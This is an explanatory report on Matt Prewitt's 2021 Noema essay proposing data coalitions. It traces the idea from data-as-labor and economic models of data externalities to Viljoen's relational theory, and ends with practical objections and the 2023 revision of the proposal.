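# Matt Prewitt's Noema essay on data coalitions: "A View of the Future of Our Data"

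## From paying people for data to bargaining over it together, 2013–2020

Matt Prewitt's essay *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* appeared in *Noema* magazine on 23 February 2021. Prewitt, a former antitrust lawyer, was then president of the RadicalxChange Foundation, a New York non-profit that develops proposals for reforming markets and democracy. The essay argues for data coalitions, which are member-controlled organisations that bargain with companies over the use of data about their members. The proposal grew out of the older, simpler idea that companies should pay people for their data.

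### Personal data, data exhaust and individual rights

Personal data is information that someone can tie to a particular person, such as an address or a medical record. Companies also collect a lot of data that people never set out to hand over, such as a phone's location, each click on a website, or a sensor's count of people walking past a shop door. These traces are usually called data exhaust. Prewitt treats data exhaust as a third kind of information, beside personal information and intellectual property, and holds that companies used to gather it almost without restriction. That claim is too strong for Europe, because European law lists location data and online identifiers among the things that can make a record personal.

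The law in question is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The main rights it gives individuals, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Data rights will not save democracy*, are to access, erase, correct and transfer the data others hold about them. The United States has no single federal law on how companies collect and share customer data, as the Mozilla Foundation notes. California passed its own law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which took effect on 1 January 2020. It lets Californians find out what a business has collected about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale.

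Under both laws, each person acts alone. A Californian can tell a company to stop selling her records, but the law gives her no bargaining agent and no say over what her brother discloses about himself.

### Data as labor

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, made the case for paying people for their data in the book *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, Lanier used the example of online translation, which looks free and automatic. Companies built these services by scraping translations that people had already made, without paying those people. Lanier wanted a universal royalty based on how much less a service would be worth if a person's contribution had never existed. The royalty might be only a few pennies per use, but there would be many thousands of uses.

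The what-if rule works badly when many people contribute the same thing. If ten thousand translators have all translated the same common phrases, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each earns almost nothing under the rule, even though removing all of them would leave no service. Lanier saw at least part of this problem. He told Wharton that he had been talking with colleagues about constant, large-scale collective bargaining on a digital network, in which contributors would settle on something like a median price "rather than a race to the bottom".

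Five years later, Lanier and four co-authors, including the Microsoft economist Glen Weyl, named the idea "data as labor". In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff et al., 2018), they argued that people who generate data do productive work and should be paid for it. They contrasted this with the prevailing view, "data as capital", which treats data as a by-product of consumption that firms are free to collect.

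Their argument is partly about income. The leading technology firms are worth about as much as Walmart or more, yet employ ten to a hundred times fewer people. By the authors' own "primitive" estimates, these firms pay labor far less than the traditional 60 to 70% of income. The argument is also about productivity, because people who get nothing for their data have little reason to make it good. Companies fall back on workarounds, such as coaxing free corrections out of a language app's users or paying strangers to label material that its producers understand far better.

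Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues give two reasons why people aren't already paid for their data, despite its value. One is habit, since people got used to free services on the early internet. The other is monopsony, a market in which a dominant buyer can hold prices down because sellers have no better option. They cite an experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which researchers varied pay at random. The supply of work changed much less than proportionally with pay, so a buyer there could cut pay and lose little work. They report a still weaker response in a Microsoft programme that rewards Bing searches with loyalty points.

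Both results came from work in progress and concern people who were already receiving some reward for a task, so they are weak evidence of what a competitive buyer would pay for browsing records that nobody made on purpose. The authors admit that users' proper share of the digital economy is unmeasured, though they doubt it is negligible. Two of the five worked at Microsoft, which by the authors' own account might benefit if users came to see themselves as producers.

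The classic answer to a dominant buyer is for the sellers to combine. In *Radical Markets* (2018), Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Weyl describe how a data labor union might work. The union signs up users by promising higher payments, and once it has enough of them it threatens Facebook or Google with a strike. Members might simply stay off the service for a day. In a more elaborate version, they would reach their accounts through the union's own platform, and the union could shut off everyone's access together, making the strike hard to break. The company would lose data and advertising revenue at once, because its users are both its workers and its customers. Posner and Weyl concede that such unions might abuse their authority. They also note that an internet provider organising a strike would need to structure itself as a labor union to avoid antitrust charges.

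Later in 2018, in the *Harvard Business Review*, Lanier and Weyl proposed a more general go-between called a "mediator of individual data", or MID. It would negotiate and collect payment for a group, so that members need not haggle over every transaction. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Data Intermediaries* counts both men among the early proponents who wanted such bodies set up as cooperatives, to stop their owners from taking advantage of the members. The commentator in Digitopoly's *Paying for Data* (2019) could not tell whether MIDs were supposed to emerge by themselves.

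The data-as-labor paper started from individual ownership, treating data as "user possessions" that should mainly benefit their owners. That approach works much less well for data than for a day's wages, which one worker can accept or refuse without revealing anything about the neighbors.

### What one person's sale does to another

In *Too Much Data* (2022), Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues analysed what happens when one person's data reveals information about others. They first circulated the paper in 2019 through the National Bureau of Economic Research. It centres on an externality, a gain or loss that a transaction causes to someone who is not party to it.

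The model has a platform and a number of users. Each user has a "type", a taste or habit, say, that the platform wants to estimate, and each user's data is a noisy reading of that type. The types follow a joint normal distribution and may be correlated, so data from one user can sharpen the platform's estimate of another. The authors call the improvement in the estimate of a user, measured as the fall in its mean squared error, the leaked information about that user. One unit of it is worth 1 to the platform and costs user *i* an amount *v*ᵢ, which is the value she puts on privacy. The platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. Payments only move money from one party to another, so the net gain to everybody is the sum, over all users, of

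(1 − *v*ᵢ) × (leaked information about user *i*).

Learning about someone whose *v*ᵢ is above 1 therefore does more harm than good.

The result arises because leaks overlap. The more other people have shared, the less a user's own data adds, and the less privacy she has left to protect. The platform needs to pay her only *v*ᵢ times the additional leak that her own sharing causes, and nothing for what it has learned about her from others. So prices fall as more people sell. In the paper's example of two similar users, once the square of the correlation passes about 0.7, the platform pays less in total for both users' data than it would for one user's alone. When the correlation is almost perfect, it buys from both even if each values her privacy at nearly four times what the information is worth to the platform.

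Under the main theorem, the market outcome is efficient if the data of every user with *v*ᵢ above 1 is uncorrelated with everyone else's. If even one such user's data is correlated with another user's, people share too much at some privacy values. Acemoglu and colleagues also give conditions under which shutting down the data market would raise total welfare, and they find that competition between platforms does not fix the problem and may make it worse.

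In a made-up example with simpler arithmetic than the model's, Ann and Ben each value their privacy at $10, and a platform gains $8 from knowing either of them fully. If neither's data reveals anything about the other, neither will sell, because the platform will pay each of them at most $8.

Now suppose that Ann's data reveals 60% of what there is to know about Ben. Her data alone is worth $8 + 0.6 × $8 = $12.80 to the platform, which can pay Ann her $10 and keep $2.80. Ben loses 0.6 × $10 = $6 of privacy without having agreed to the sale. With $4 of privacy left, he would now sell the rest of his data for $4, but the platform would not buy it because it is worth only $3.20 to the platform. Together Ann and Ben lose $16 of privacy, while the platform gains data worth $12.80. Someone bargaining for both would refuse the sale, because the platform could not afford to cover their loss.

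The problem is worse if Ben's data also reveals 60% about Ann and each expects the other to sell. Each then has only $4 worth of privacy left to protect and will accept $4 for it. The platform pays a total of $8 for information worth $16 to it, and Ann and Ben give up privacy they value at $20.

This does not show that most data sales are harmful. If the platform had gained $12 per person, both sales would have been worth making on balance, and a joint negotiator would only have had to get a better price. Acemoglu and colleagues prove what follows if enough people value their privacy above what the platform gains, but how many people do is an empirical question. As a remedy, they suggest a mediator that transforms each user's data before the platform receives it, removing the correlation with other people's data. This mediator would not bargain on users' behalf.

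Externalities can also be positive, in which case individuals may share too little data. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that many economists expect this, because data supports innovation that benefits many more people than those who supplied it. In medical research, for example, Henderson and Prewitt (2023) point out in *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents* that the largest available breast cancer datasets hold 3 to 5 million images, while hospitals and labs around the world withhold billions of mammograms to protect privacy.

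Their other example is a customer who sends a DNA sample to the testing company 23andMe and learns something about their ancestry. Relatives who wanted to keep that information private lose out, patients may gain from research on the sample, and people with similar genes may later face discrimination from insurers. Whether the deal looks good or bad changes as more of these people are considered.

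The same goes for Ann and Ben, whose joint loss exceeded the platform's gain by $3.20. If Ann's data also brought strangers a medical benefit worth more than $3.20, the sale should go ahead, and a negotiator who answered only to Ann and Ben would be wrong to block it. Group bargaining addresses harm within the group but can still neglect the effects on other people.

### The Data Freedom Act and the case for shared control

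RadicalxChange put collective bargaining into a legislative outline called the Data Freedom Act, which is the foundation's proposal and not a statute. The foundation's own pages give different dates for it. Erichsen and Prewitt (2020) write in *Solving the Social Dilemma* that RadicalxChange sketched it in 2019, while Henderson and Prewitt write that the foundation released it in 2020. Both may be right if a draft came first. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal Data Cooperatives Could Give Us More Power Over Our Data* names Prewitt among the writers of the initial draft, and he was citing the Act by 20 June 2020, when he gave the talk *Collective Bargaining for Data*.

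As Henderson and Prewitt describe it, the Act would create data coalitions, a new kind of legal entity with a fiduciary duty to act loyally and carefully in their members' interest. Companies would have to work with coalitions to get the best recent data for tasks such as targeted advertising or AI training. A regulatory framework would oversee the coalitions and provide for mediating their conflicts, auditing their accounts and sharing profits between them. These provisions respond to the externality problem, since one coalition's deal can expose another coalition's members just as Ann's exposed Ben.

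A later project page, RadicalxChange's *The Data Freedom Act*, presents the same proposal mainly as a way of paying people for digital labor. The two descriptions are compatible in principle but could lead a coalition to make different choices. A coalition meant to raise its members' incomes will be tempted by offers that one meant to protect its members would turn down.

On 5 November 2020, RadicalxChange published a post by Erichsen and Prewitt in response to *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about manipulation by social networks. Of the short pieces from this period, it explains the reasoning most fully. Erichsen and Prewitt reject the two usual answers to who should control data.

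Erichsen and Prewitt argue that it is impossible for individuals to have total control over their own data. An inbox, for example, holds thousands of messages that also sit in other people's inboxes. If I have total control over mine, I can pass those messages to a third party, and then my correspondents do not have total control over theirs. Erichsen and Prewitt anticipate the objection that an email between two people was never one person's data. They respond by asking what data does belong to one person, since friends shape one another's preferences and a genome contains information about parents and cousins. Such data is relational, meaning that it reveals facts about several people at once and arises from them. Viljoen has built a legal theory on a similar idea.

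The argument succeeds against total individual control, but the email and the genome are different problems. An email involves a few known parties, and requiring all of them to consent would protect each one without a coalition. Nobody can list everyone affected by the use of a genome, or of a shopping habit that helps a company predict the behavior of thousands of strangers. In those cases individual consent is unworkable and some form of collective decision looks necessary. The argument also doesn't rule out more limited individual rights, such as a right to see a record or correct an error, because they don't require anyone to have full control over the record.

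Erichsen and Prewitt do not apply their theory strictly when choosing practical examples. They blame the present situation on the "false idea" that our information belongs to us, yet they include the Data Dividend Project among their good examples, even though its main aim was to establish and enforce data property rights under the CCPA. They admit that not every project on their list fits their vision, and say that one has to start somewhere.

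Erichsen and Prewitt also reject letting government regulators dictate what companies may do with data, which they argue would take "superhuman knowledge". Some people want to share widely or sell, others want to keep everything private, and most have half-formed views that depend on the context. *Too Much Data* lends this some support, since it finds that a tax set separately for each person's data could in theory restore the best outcome but dismisses the idea as impractical. But the objection applies best to decisions that ought to vary from person to person. A legislature can ban the sale of location records to stalkers without knowing anybody's preferences. Erichsen and Prewitt also write that bargaining bodies are as open to corruption as governments are and need close monitoring, so somebody with public authority would still have to watch the negotiators.

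## What the February 2021 essay argues and proposes

Prewitt wrote the essay in 2021 as a message from 2022. Its narrator looks back on the success of data coalitions, which legislatures created by law in 2021. In reality, no legislature passed such a law. The framing lets Prewitt describe a working institution rather than a bill, but it also makes some predictions read like evidence. The narrator reports that consumers are happier, that competition has increased, and that any entrepreneur with a good idea has "the same shot" at large datasets as Amazon and Google. The essay offers no data for these predictions, so readers can test only its reasoning and legal design.

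### Why data "cannot be owned"

The core of the argument has four steps:

1. Data always concerns, and comes from, an indefinite number of people.
2. It gains its value through aggregation, because one person's records help a company predict what others will do.
3. So when one person discloses or withholds data, the choice affects countless others.
4. So people should make decisions about data together and democratically, not one by one.

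To support the first step, Prewitt reuses the examples of shared genes and friends' shared desires from his 2020 post with Erichsen, and adds that his address is "my father's son's address". The new example is close to wordplay, since his father's son is Prewitt himself, although an address does also reveal where the rest of a household lives. "Always" goes too far, because a randomly chosen password reveals nothing about anyone else. But the argument doesn't need "always", since companies most want data that predicts behavior.

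The second step explains why companies exploit these connections. The legal scholar Viljoen, who makes the same point at greater length, argues that the links between people's data are the reason companies collect so much of it, not an accidental by-product.

Gmail illustrates the third step. Once most of the people you wrote to used Gmail, keeping your messages away from Google was hardly worth the trouble. Prewitt describes a general pattern in which a new app gives early users some advantage at work or among friends, others join to keep up, and together they reveal so much about the holdouts that the holdouts give in too. This is an informal version of the economists' result about falling privacy prices. Prewitt isn't simply arguing for more privacy, because withholding data can also do harm, as when someone refuses to take part in contact tracing that could stop a virus.

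### Sovereignty and open data

Prewitt uses these steps to argue against two groups of reformers. The first wants to give people "sovereignty" over their own information, which he compares to thousands of people owning different threads in the same blanket. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Selling Your Data without Selling Your Soul* states this view plainly, saying that individuals would ideally have property rights over personal information and could "control and monetize their own data". Viljoen lists well-known supporters of similar ideas, including Andrew Yang, whose presidential platform included a right to data property, and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, whose Solid project promises "true data ownership".

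Prewitt's blanket image is a good reply to people who want data sovereignty as a form of property, because two correspondents can't both have total control over a shared email. But some defenders of sovereignty don't want property. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) defends data sovereignty but denies that personal data is a tradable commodity, and would protect it as a human right instead. Prewitt's image does little damage to this position, which is coherent because everyone can hold a right against abuse at the same time. Viljoen has a better objection, which is that individual rights leave some people unprotected. In her example, a company called TattooView AI collects images of Adam's tattoo, which then help the authorities classify another man, Ben, as a suspected gang member and detain him. Paying Adam does nothing for Ben. A fundamental right over his own data may protect Adam,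 but it leaves Ben exposed, although both men have the same interest in the matter.

The other group wants open data, meaning data that anyone may copy and use without permission. Prewitt replies that free information has always concentrated power in whoever owns the fastest information-processing machines. If anyone may use a dataset, the richest technology companies will get the most out of it, and their lead will grow.

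That is plausible for a huge pile of browsing records, which few organisations have the computing power to exploit, but it is doubtful as a universal law. A start-up with no data of its own may gain proportionally more from a public dataset than Google does, and closing the dataset would hurt the start-up more. Prewitt's own imagined future includes wide access to large datasets, so his objection to open data is about who sets the terms. Terms can also be set without coalitions. Under the European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022, public bodies that let others re-use protected data may charge start-ups, small firms and non-commercial researchers less, or nothing.

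### Responsibilities in place of rights

If no one has a separate "my data", the individual's place in a legal tradition built on individual rights is unclear. Prewitt answers that individuals stay at the center, but as bearers of responsibilities. No one can have an absolute right to information that belongs to many interconnected people, but each person decides what to do with the information within reach, and those decisions help or harm others. He concludes that such decisions should resemble voting, which he calls an exercise of responsibility, more than spending money, which he calls an exercise of power.

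Prewitt argues that before coalitions, people had the responsibility but no useful way to act on it. One person staying off Gmail for the sake of friends achieved nothing, but a vote by a million members on whether to accept a service could achieve a lot.

The contact-tracing example shows a difficulty with the otherwise attractive comparison with voting. Unlike an election, which includes more or less everybody who must live with the result, a coalition includes people who have chosen to join it, often because they already agree. If a privacy coalition votes against contact tracing, its members have voted responsibly by their own standards, but the neighbors who catch the virus had no vote.

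### The printing press and the first copyright act

Prewitt supports the case for new law with the history of the printing press. Gutenberg's press gave writers a larger potential audience but less control, because they didn't own the machines. If a writer rented a press and printed a handful of copies that sold well, bigger publishers would rush out their own editions and leave the writer with neither profit nor credit. Governments eventually responded with censorship, which the more progressive ones later dropped, and with copyright, beginning with a British act of 1710. Prewitt concludes that a powerful new information technology shifts power towards the owners of the machines, and that the law has to restore the balance.

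Prewitt gives the original term of copyright as 21 years from the writing of a text, which is wrong for new books. The *Statute of Anne* (1710) gave 21 years only to books already in print, counted from 10 April 1710. A new book got 14 years from its first publication, and the right then returned to the author for another 14 if the author was still alive, for a maximum of 28. Neither term ran from the date of writing. The error doesn't affect Prewitt's complaint that modern terms are far longer.

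The motives behind the Statute of Anne are more of a problem for Prewitt, who describes copyright as a 300-year project of "arming authors against exploitation". Deazley (2008) writes in *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710* that the act began with a petition from influential booksellers, who complained that others were reprinting their books. The first draft treated copies as property with no time limit. Parliament cut the reference to "undoubted property", limited the term and renamed the measure an act "for the Encouragement of Learning". Deazley argues that the act's main purpose was to keep useful books coming, through a bargain between authors, booksellers and readers. Authors could also sell their right, usually to a bookseller. The House of Lords added the only clause that mentioned authors alone, which returned the right to them after 14 years.

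Copyright is also individual property, the remedy Prewitt rejects for data. He knows this, and claims only that copyright and coalitions address the same problem. The history therefore gives some support to the view that new technology calls for new law, but none to the choice of coalitions in particular. One detail in it fits his design better than anything he cites. The Lords seem to have understood that a right the weaker party can sell will often end up with the stronger party, so they made the right return to the weaker party. Under Prewitt's proposal, too, people would hand over their data rights only for a time.

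### How a data coalition would work

A person first chooses a coalition. In the 2022 Prewitt imagines, coalitions specialise by type of data and by outlook. Some focus on privacy, some on research, some on stopping social media platforms from harming democracy, and some on earning revenue for members. The law requires that members fully control their coalition, and they vote directly or through delegates. The coalition negotiates privacy policies and terms of service with companies for all its members. It owes them strong fiduciary duties, and Prewitt compares it to a credit union or an old-fashioned mutual insurance company. A member who loses a vote can accept the result or move to another coalition.

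The coalition's main bargaining tool is the "strike". If it can't agree terms with Slack, the workplace messaging service, its members can't use Slack. In Posner and Weyl's earlier version, users would stop using a service to pressure the company. In Prewitt's essay, the loss of the service seems to follow from the law, because the company may not use members' data without a deal. Prewitt's narrator recalls that people "fretted" about this at first. Prewitt expects the threat of strikes to improve companies' terms, make room for smaller competitors, and encourage services that work with one another instead of locking their users in.

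In one example, a sensor records that an unidentified person walked past a branch of CVS, an American pharmacy chain, on a Saturday afternoon. Under Prewitt's proposal, that person's coalition, "alongside others", negotiates how CVS may use even this record. When Chris G (2021) posted the essay to an online forum, another member asked how CVS would find the coalition of someone it hadn't identified.

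The words "alongside others" suggest that the coalitions would jointly settle terms for all foot-traffic counts, so CVS wouldn't look up the passer-by. That could work, but a rule that binds CVS whoever walks past looks less like a bargain for members and more like a regulation written by a group of private associations.

Prewitt also leaves unclear how the proposal applies to data from people who join no coalition. Companies would have to negotiate for data "concerning anyone who had joined" one, and the essay claims that all data concerns many people. On a broad reading, if a man sends his DNA to a testing company and his cousin belongs to a coalition, the company needs the coalition's agreement because the sample also concerns the cousin. If the rule is narrower than that, non-members can go on revealing information about members as before.

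### The three legal conditions

Prewitt doesn't think that coalitions could arise from grassroots organising or new technology alone. Lawmakers would have to do three things.

The essay argues that the law would have to make coalitions *necessary counterparties*, meaning that a company must deal with them before it may use certain data. Otherwise, large technology companies would bypass the coalitions and collect data from whichever individuals would accept the least for it.

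They would also have to write special regulations to keep coalitions independent of the businesses that exploit data and make sure that coalitions served their members. The regulations would also guide the settlement of disputes between coalitions whose members' data overlaps, which on Prewitt's theory means nearly all coalitions.

Individual data rights, such as those under the GDPR and the CCPA, would also have to be temporarily delegable. A coalition can't carry out a shared decision if only its individual members can exercise the rights involved. Prewitt says that a strict ban on delegation would weaken coalitions just as "right to work" laws weaken labor unions. The effect would in fact be worse, because those laws stop unions from requiring workers to pay dues but still let them bargain for the whole workplace, while a coalition without delegated rights might have nothing to bargain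 with.

The European Union's Data Governance Act regulates go-betweens for data, including data cooperatives. Its preamble comes close to Prewitt's second condition. A go-between must be legally separate from its provider's other businesses, may not use the data for other purposes (except to improve its own service), and owes a fiduciary duty to the individuals it serves. The preamble is much more cautious about delegation. It describes GDPR rights as personal and says people cannot waive them, though a go-between may help people use them, for instance to give or withdraw consent. This may be compatible with Prewitt's proposal, since lending a right temporarily isn't the same as waiving it. But if a member can take the right back in the middle of a negotiation, the company has less reason to fear a strike. RadicalxChange's *A Letter on Data Governance and Democracy*, which Prewitt signed,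 lists bans on delegating data rights among the "troubling characteristics" of recent policy. The European act contains nothing like the duty to deal with coalitions, the condition that would give them most of their power.

### What remains of data as labor

The essay never uses the phrase "data as labor", but it keeps much of that idea. Prewitt calls coalitions "collective bargaining agents", compares them to unions, lets them strike and complains that companies use data exhaust to train algorithms that imitate people's intellectual work. He also allows coalitions whose purpose is to earn money, though money is only one of the things a coalition might seek. Unlike Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, who treated data as users' possessions and asked why nobody paid for it, Prewitt starts with data that no individual can own.

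RadicalxChange hasn't settled on one account. On its project page for the Data Freedom Act, it still treats data as "digital labor", promises ordinary people a new source of income and presents the Act as a way to prevent AI from making human labor worthless. Three months before the essay, Erichsen and Prewitt also gave redistributing money and power as one of two reasons for collective bargaining.

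Car workers bargain over wages without owning the cars, so people could bargain over pay for data without owning the data. A coalition would have trouble dividing the money, though. A wage goes to the person who did the work, but if data really can't be separated into individual contributions, it is unclear whose work a given payment rewards. And if one person's DNA sample reveals a cousin's genes, the cousin seems to have some claim to the payment too. Prewitt doesn't explain how a revenue coalition would share out its income.

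### From shared data to shared governance

Prewitt moves from "this choice affects others" to "others should share in making it" without stating the principle this depends on, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Nobody applies this principle without limits. When a family sells its house cheaply, the price affects the whole street, but the neighbors don't get a vote. So the argument works only if the effects of data are large or hard to escape, as they are with genetic records and with services that everyone's colleagues already use.

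Even then, several institutions fit the premise. Ben-Shahar (2018), in *Data Pollution*, also starts from the harm that one person's information does to others and to the public, but he draws on environmental law and asks whether governments could adapt limits on production, carbon taxes and liability for emissions. His standard example, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reports in *A view from DC*, is Strava, a fitness app whose published maps of running routes revealed secret military bases. A coalition of runners might have voted to publish those maps. Huq (2022), in *The Public Trust in Data*, likewise observes that personal data is "no longer just personal", and proposes a public trust, in which the state looks after a resource for everyone's benefit. The data trust that Houser and Bagby (2023) examine puts an independent fiduciary between the large technology companies and the people their data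 describes, and could protect a group without requiring its members to vote.

Prewitt wants people to treat data like a police force or a water system, comparisons that lean towards public control. In most places, both are public services that cover everyone in an area, and a resident who dislikes the police can't switch to a different force.

Collective choice also does not make individual rights unnecessary. Viljoen imagines a homeowner, Alice, who installs a video doorbell and joins an app that shares alerts with the police. Her neighbors Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black, may both gain some security from the camera, but Cara runs a greater risk of violence from the police or other neighbors. If all three belonged to one coalition and it approved the doorbell by two votes to one, Cara would have had a say but would be no safer. A legal limit on sharing the footage, or a right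 she could enforce alone, would protect her better.

Prewitt could best reply that coalitions would work within the law and handle the questions that law handles badly. Erichsen and Prewitt had already argued that people's wishes about data vary too much for regulators to follow. Prewitt adds that society needs "nimble democratic decisions" about information, and legislatures seldom act quickly. A trustee could decide quickly, but members of a coalition can outvote its leaders or leave. Individual rights allow for people's differences, but they don't stop each person from giving in because everyone else has.

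This is a decent case for coalitions where opinions differ and most of the consequences stay among the members, but it relies on claims about variety, speed and accountability rather than on the fact that data is shared. Where the consequences reach other people, the freedom to choose among coalitions may bring back the problem that coalitions were supposed to solve. A company that can no longer buy data from the cheapest individuals can buy it from the cheapest coalition and use it to learn about everybody else. Whether the company would be allowed to do this would depend on the rules for disputes between coalitions with overlapping data, which Prewitt covers in one sentence.

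## Responses, objections and the 2023 revision

### Replies to the essay and support for the wider idea

Nathan Gardels, *Noema*'s editor-in-chief, wrote a companion piece to Prewitt's essay called *Governing Our Data*. It mostly restates Prewitt's argument and adds a historical parallel. Mass industry led to new laws protecting collective bargaining, and Gardels expects the data economy to do the same. He predicts that Prewitt's vision will "inexorably come to pass", sooner or later, to the extent that it fits the "internal logic" of that economy.

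The forecast has no date, so it is hard to prove wrong, and it is hard to reconcile with the essay itself. Prewitt warned readers that "we're going to have to fight for it" and listed three things that lawmakers would have to do. The labor parallel supports Prewitt's view, because unions won their legal protections through strikes and legislation. The forecast is also an endorsement from the essay's own publisher, so it is weak evidence of how outsiders received the essay.

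Support for the wider idea of collective bargaining over data is easier to document, though much of it came from people close to RadicalxChange. In November 2021 Divya Siddarth, a political economist at Microsoft and a researcher at the foundation, presented a plan for data cooperatives at a Stanford conference. According to Stanford HAI, the cooperatives would act as fiduciaries for their members, limiting who could view, store, use or buy the members' shared data and passing the benefits back in money or in kind.

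Siddarth names several working examples, including Wikipedia, groups in Taiwan that own the data from pollution sensors, and Driver's Seat, a cooperative of ride-hailing drivers. These examples show that people can pool data and run the pool themselves, but they don't involve bargaining with a reluctant company. Duncan (2023), in *Data protection beyond data rights*, describes Driver's Seat as a service that helps drivers work out when and where to drive to earn more from platforms like Uber. Siddarth openly acknowledges hurdles, such as tracing where data came from, pricing it and earning members' trust.

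A broader group, including Acemoglu, Viljoen and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, signed the open letter that RadicalxChange published in August 2021. The signatories call data "a shared resource to be responsibly governed" and want independent, democratically accountable go-betweens. They don't mention strikes or a legal duty to deal with those go-betweens, so they support Prewitt's premise more than his design. Some signatories may not have held the premise very firmly. The letter's first principle rejects individual data ownership, yet two people signed on behalf of The Data Union, and Duncan quotes an American group of that name telling visitors "you #OwnYourData".

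### Viljoen's relational theory

Salomé Viljoen develops the premise in much more detail in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), which distinguishes two relations that a flow of data creates. The vertical relation is between a person and the company that collects her data, and contracts and privacy law govern it. The horizontal relation is among people the data groups together because they share a feature. When Adam uploads a picture of his tattoo, he enters a vertical relation with TattooView AI and a horizontal one with Ben and everyone else who has that tattoo.

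Ben has an interest in the whole category of tattoo data, even though any single picture may matter little to him. If Adam had refused, somebody else's picture would have done just as well. Many people can be affected in this way. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica collected data directly from 270,000 users of an app, obtained about 87 million profiles through their social networks, and used them to train a system for targeting political advertisements.

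Viljoen criticises two kinds of reform for dealing only with the vertical relation. Ownership reforms would let people sell their data or earn a wage for it. She grants that they might spread some of the money, but argues that payment tempts people to disclose more and that those who most need the income face the most pressure to sell. Reforms based on individual control treat data as an extension of the person and give each person rights that nobody can buy. These are stronger, but they can block useful projects by letting individuals withhold data that a public service needs.

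Viljoen's main example is a town prone to drought. A company, Watercorp, records each household's water use and may sell what it learns to advertisers, insurers and employers. A public authority, Waterorg, collects the same records to share out scarce water fairly. Cate, a resident, objects to Waterorg's collection. Withholding her records wouldn't help her, because Waterorg can infer her habits from similar households nearby. If many residents withheld theirs, Waterorg's plan for sharing water would get worse for everyone, especially the poor districts most exposed to shortages. Consent and payment alone don't distinguish Watercorp from Waterorg. Viljoen distinguishes them because residents can help decide what Waterorg does, and on that condition she would accept even compulsory collection.

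Prewitt proposes a different remedy, coalitions that people choose to join and can leave, and that get their power from rights their members lend them. Viljoen warns that private trusts built by pooling individual rights often recognise only the people who supply the data and neglect those on whom companies use it. A coalition of Adams would have this fault. Viljoen looks mainly to public bodies, such as statistical agencies, libraries and public trusts, though she also sees a place for workers' data collectives where people trust neither companies nor the government.

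A public body can represent Ben whether or not he has supplied any data, which is a real advantage. But one of Viljoen's own examples counts against relying on it. The US immigration agency ICE bought access to phone-location records and used them to find and detain undocumented immigrants. ICE answers to an elected government, but the people it detained had no vote. Public control protects people only if the public includes them. (Viljoen and Prewitt later worked together, as two of the writers of a 2026 framework for bargaining over AI training data.)

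Freedman (2023), in *Data Unions*, a note in the *California Law Review*, starts from Viljoen's theory but returns to bargaining. Data would go first to a union with elected leaders, and companies that wanted it would have to negotiate with the union. Members would get no individual payments, since these would encourage them to hand over more data. The union would charge companies fees to cover its costs. Freedman says other writers on data unions saw them only as a way to get users paid. That is unfair to Prewitt, whose essay included coalitions for privacy, research and protecting democracy.

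### Practical objections

**Finding an unidentified person's coalition.** When the forum member asked about CVS and the anonymous passer-by, Chris G replied that "all of this is unworkable" but that it "gets the pot stirring". Identifying the passer-by to find their coalition would invade privacy more than the count does. It would be better to attach the rule to the place. Freedman considers unions based on geography, and a union for the district around the shop could set terms for every sensor there. Local rules usually cover visitors, and these terms would too. But residents would no longer choose their coalition, and that choice was a large part of what Prewitt offered them.

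**Members who leak or sell.** A member can undercut her coalition by selling her data privately. If the law required buyers to deal with coalitions, a large company could not lawfully buy from her and would risk a lot by trying. The law would be much less effective against a small broker abroad or a screenshot sent to a friend. Henderson and Prewitt concede that stopping a determined member is, strictly speaking, impossible, and they try instead to make leaked data less valuable.

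Freedman describes how one data coalition can harm another's members. He imagines next-door neighbors, A and B, who lead similar lives. A's union gives location data to anyone who asks, while B's guards it closely, but a company can still build a profile of B from A's movements. Freedman proposes a single union for the whole area, so that A and B would live under one policy and could both vote on it. This union would be nested inside state, regional and national unions, so that a small town could share in New York City's bargaining power.

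This works fairly well for location data. It works less well for genetic data, since cousins may live in different states, or for shopping habits, which reveal something about people of the same age and income everywhere. Only the national union could cover those cases, and it would look a lot like a legislature. Freedman also admits that anyone who disagrees with the neighbors would be bound by their policy.

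Duncan doubts that people outside niche communities will take part in a "constant stream of referendums" about data, and Freedman leaves open whether citizens know enough about data to vote on it. Viljoen gives reason to expect apathy, since companies make data collection as painless as they can and the people affected don't yet see themselves as a group.

The best reply is delegation, which Prewitt's essay allowed. A member could pick a coalition, vote for its leaders now and then, and leave the details to them. This requires much less of members, but few of them will be watching the leaders. Duncan notes that monitoring go-betweens for misconduct, and getting redress, would take a lot of time and money. Delegation therefore needs a regulator or an outside auditor to monitor the leaders.

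### Starting without the state

By 2023 there was little practical experience to test these replies against. Duncan found the data union model "largely unrealised". The Dutch Data Union, for example, wanted to bargain with Facebook and Google but was still teaching digital literacy and lobbying for new policies. Duncan also describes how Foodora pulled out of Canada after food couriers there won the right to unionise in 2020, although union pressure got about 3.5 million dollars for those who lost work.

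In a report published by RadicalxChange in June 2023, Jack Henderson and Prewitt admit that without comprehensive support from policy, coalitions "have struggled to gain momentum". They don't expect that support soon, because the necessary laws would run against powerful interests. Prewitt had written in the 2021 essay that the era of coalitions "could not have started without support from lawmakers". He and Henderson now ask what coalitions can do without the state. They still think coalitions will need it eventually, but in their revised plan coalitions grow first and earn lawmakers' attention by their size.

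That is a sensible response to legislatures that won't act, but it loosens the conditions Prewitt set. In 2021 he wanted coalitions to be wholly independent of businesses with customer data. Henderson and Prewitt include such businesses among the bodies that could become coalitions. In a footnote they suggest that a monopoly platform could play "a state-like role", regulating the coalitions that operate inside it.

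Henderson and Prewitt still base their argument for coalitions on how data affects other people. In the 23andMe example, the verdict on a DNA sale changes as each additional affected group is counted. They conclude that the price two parties agree on can't measure what data is worth to society. For instance, the location of an oasis would go to a buyer who wants to fence it off rather than to a lost hiker.

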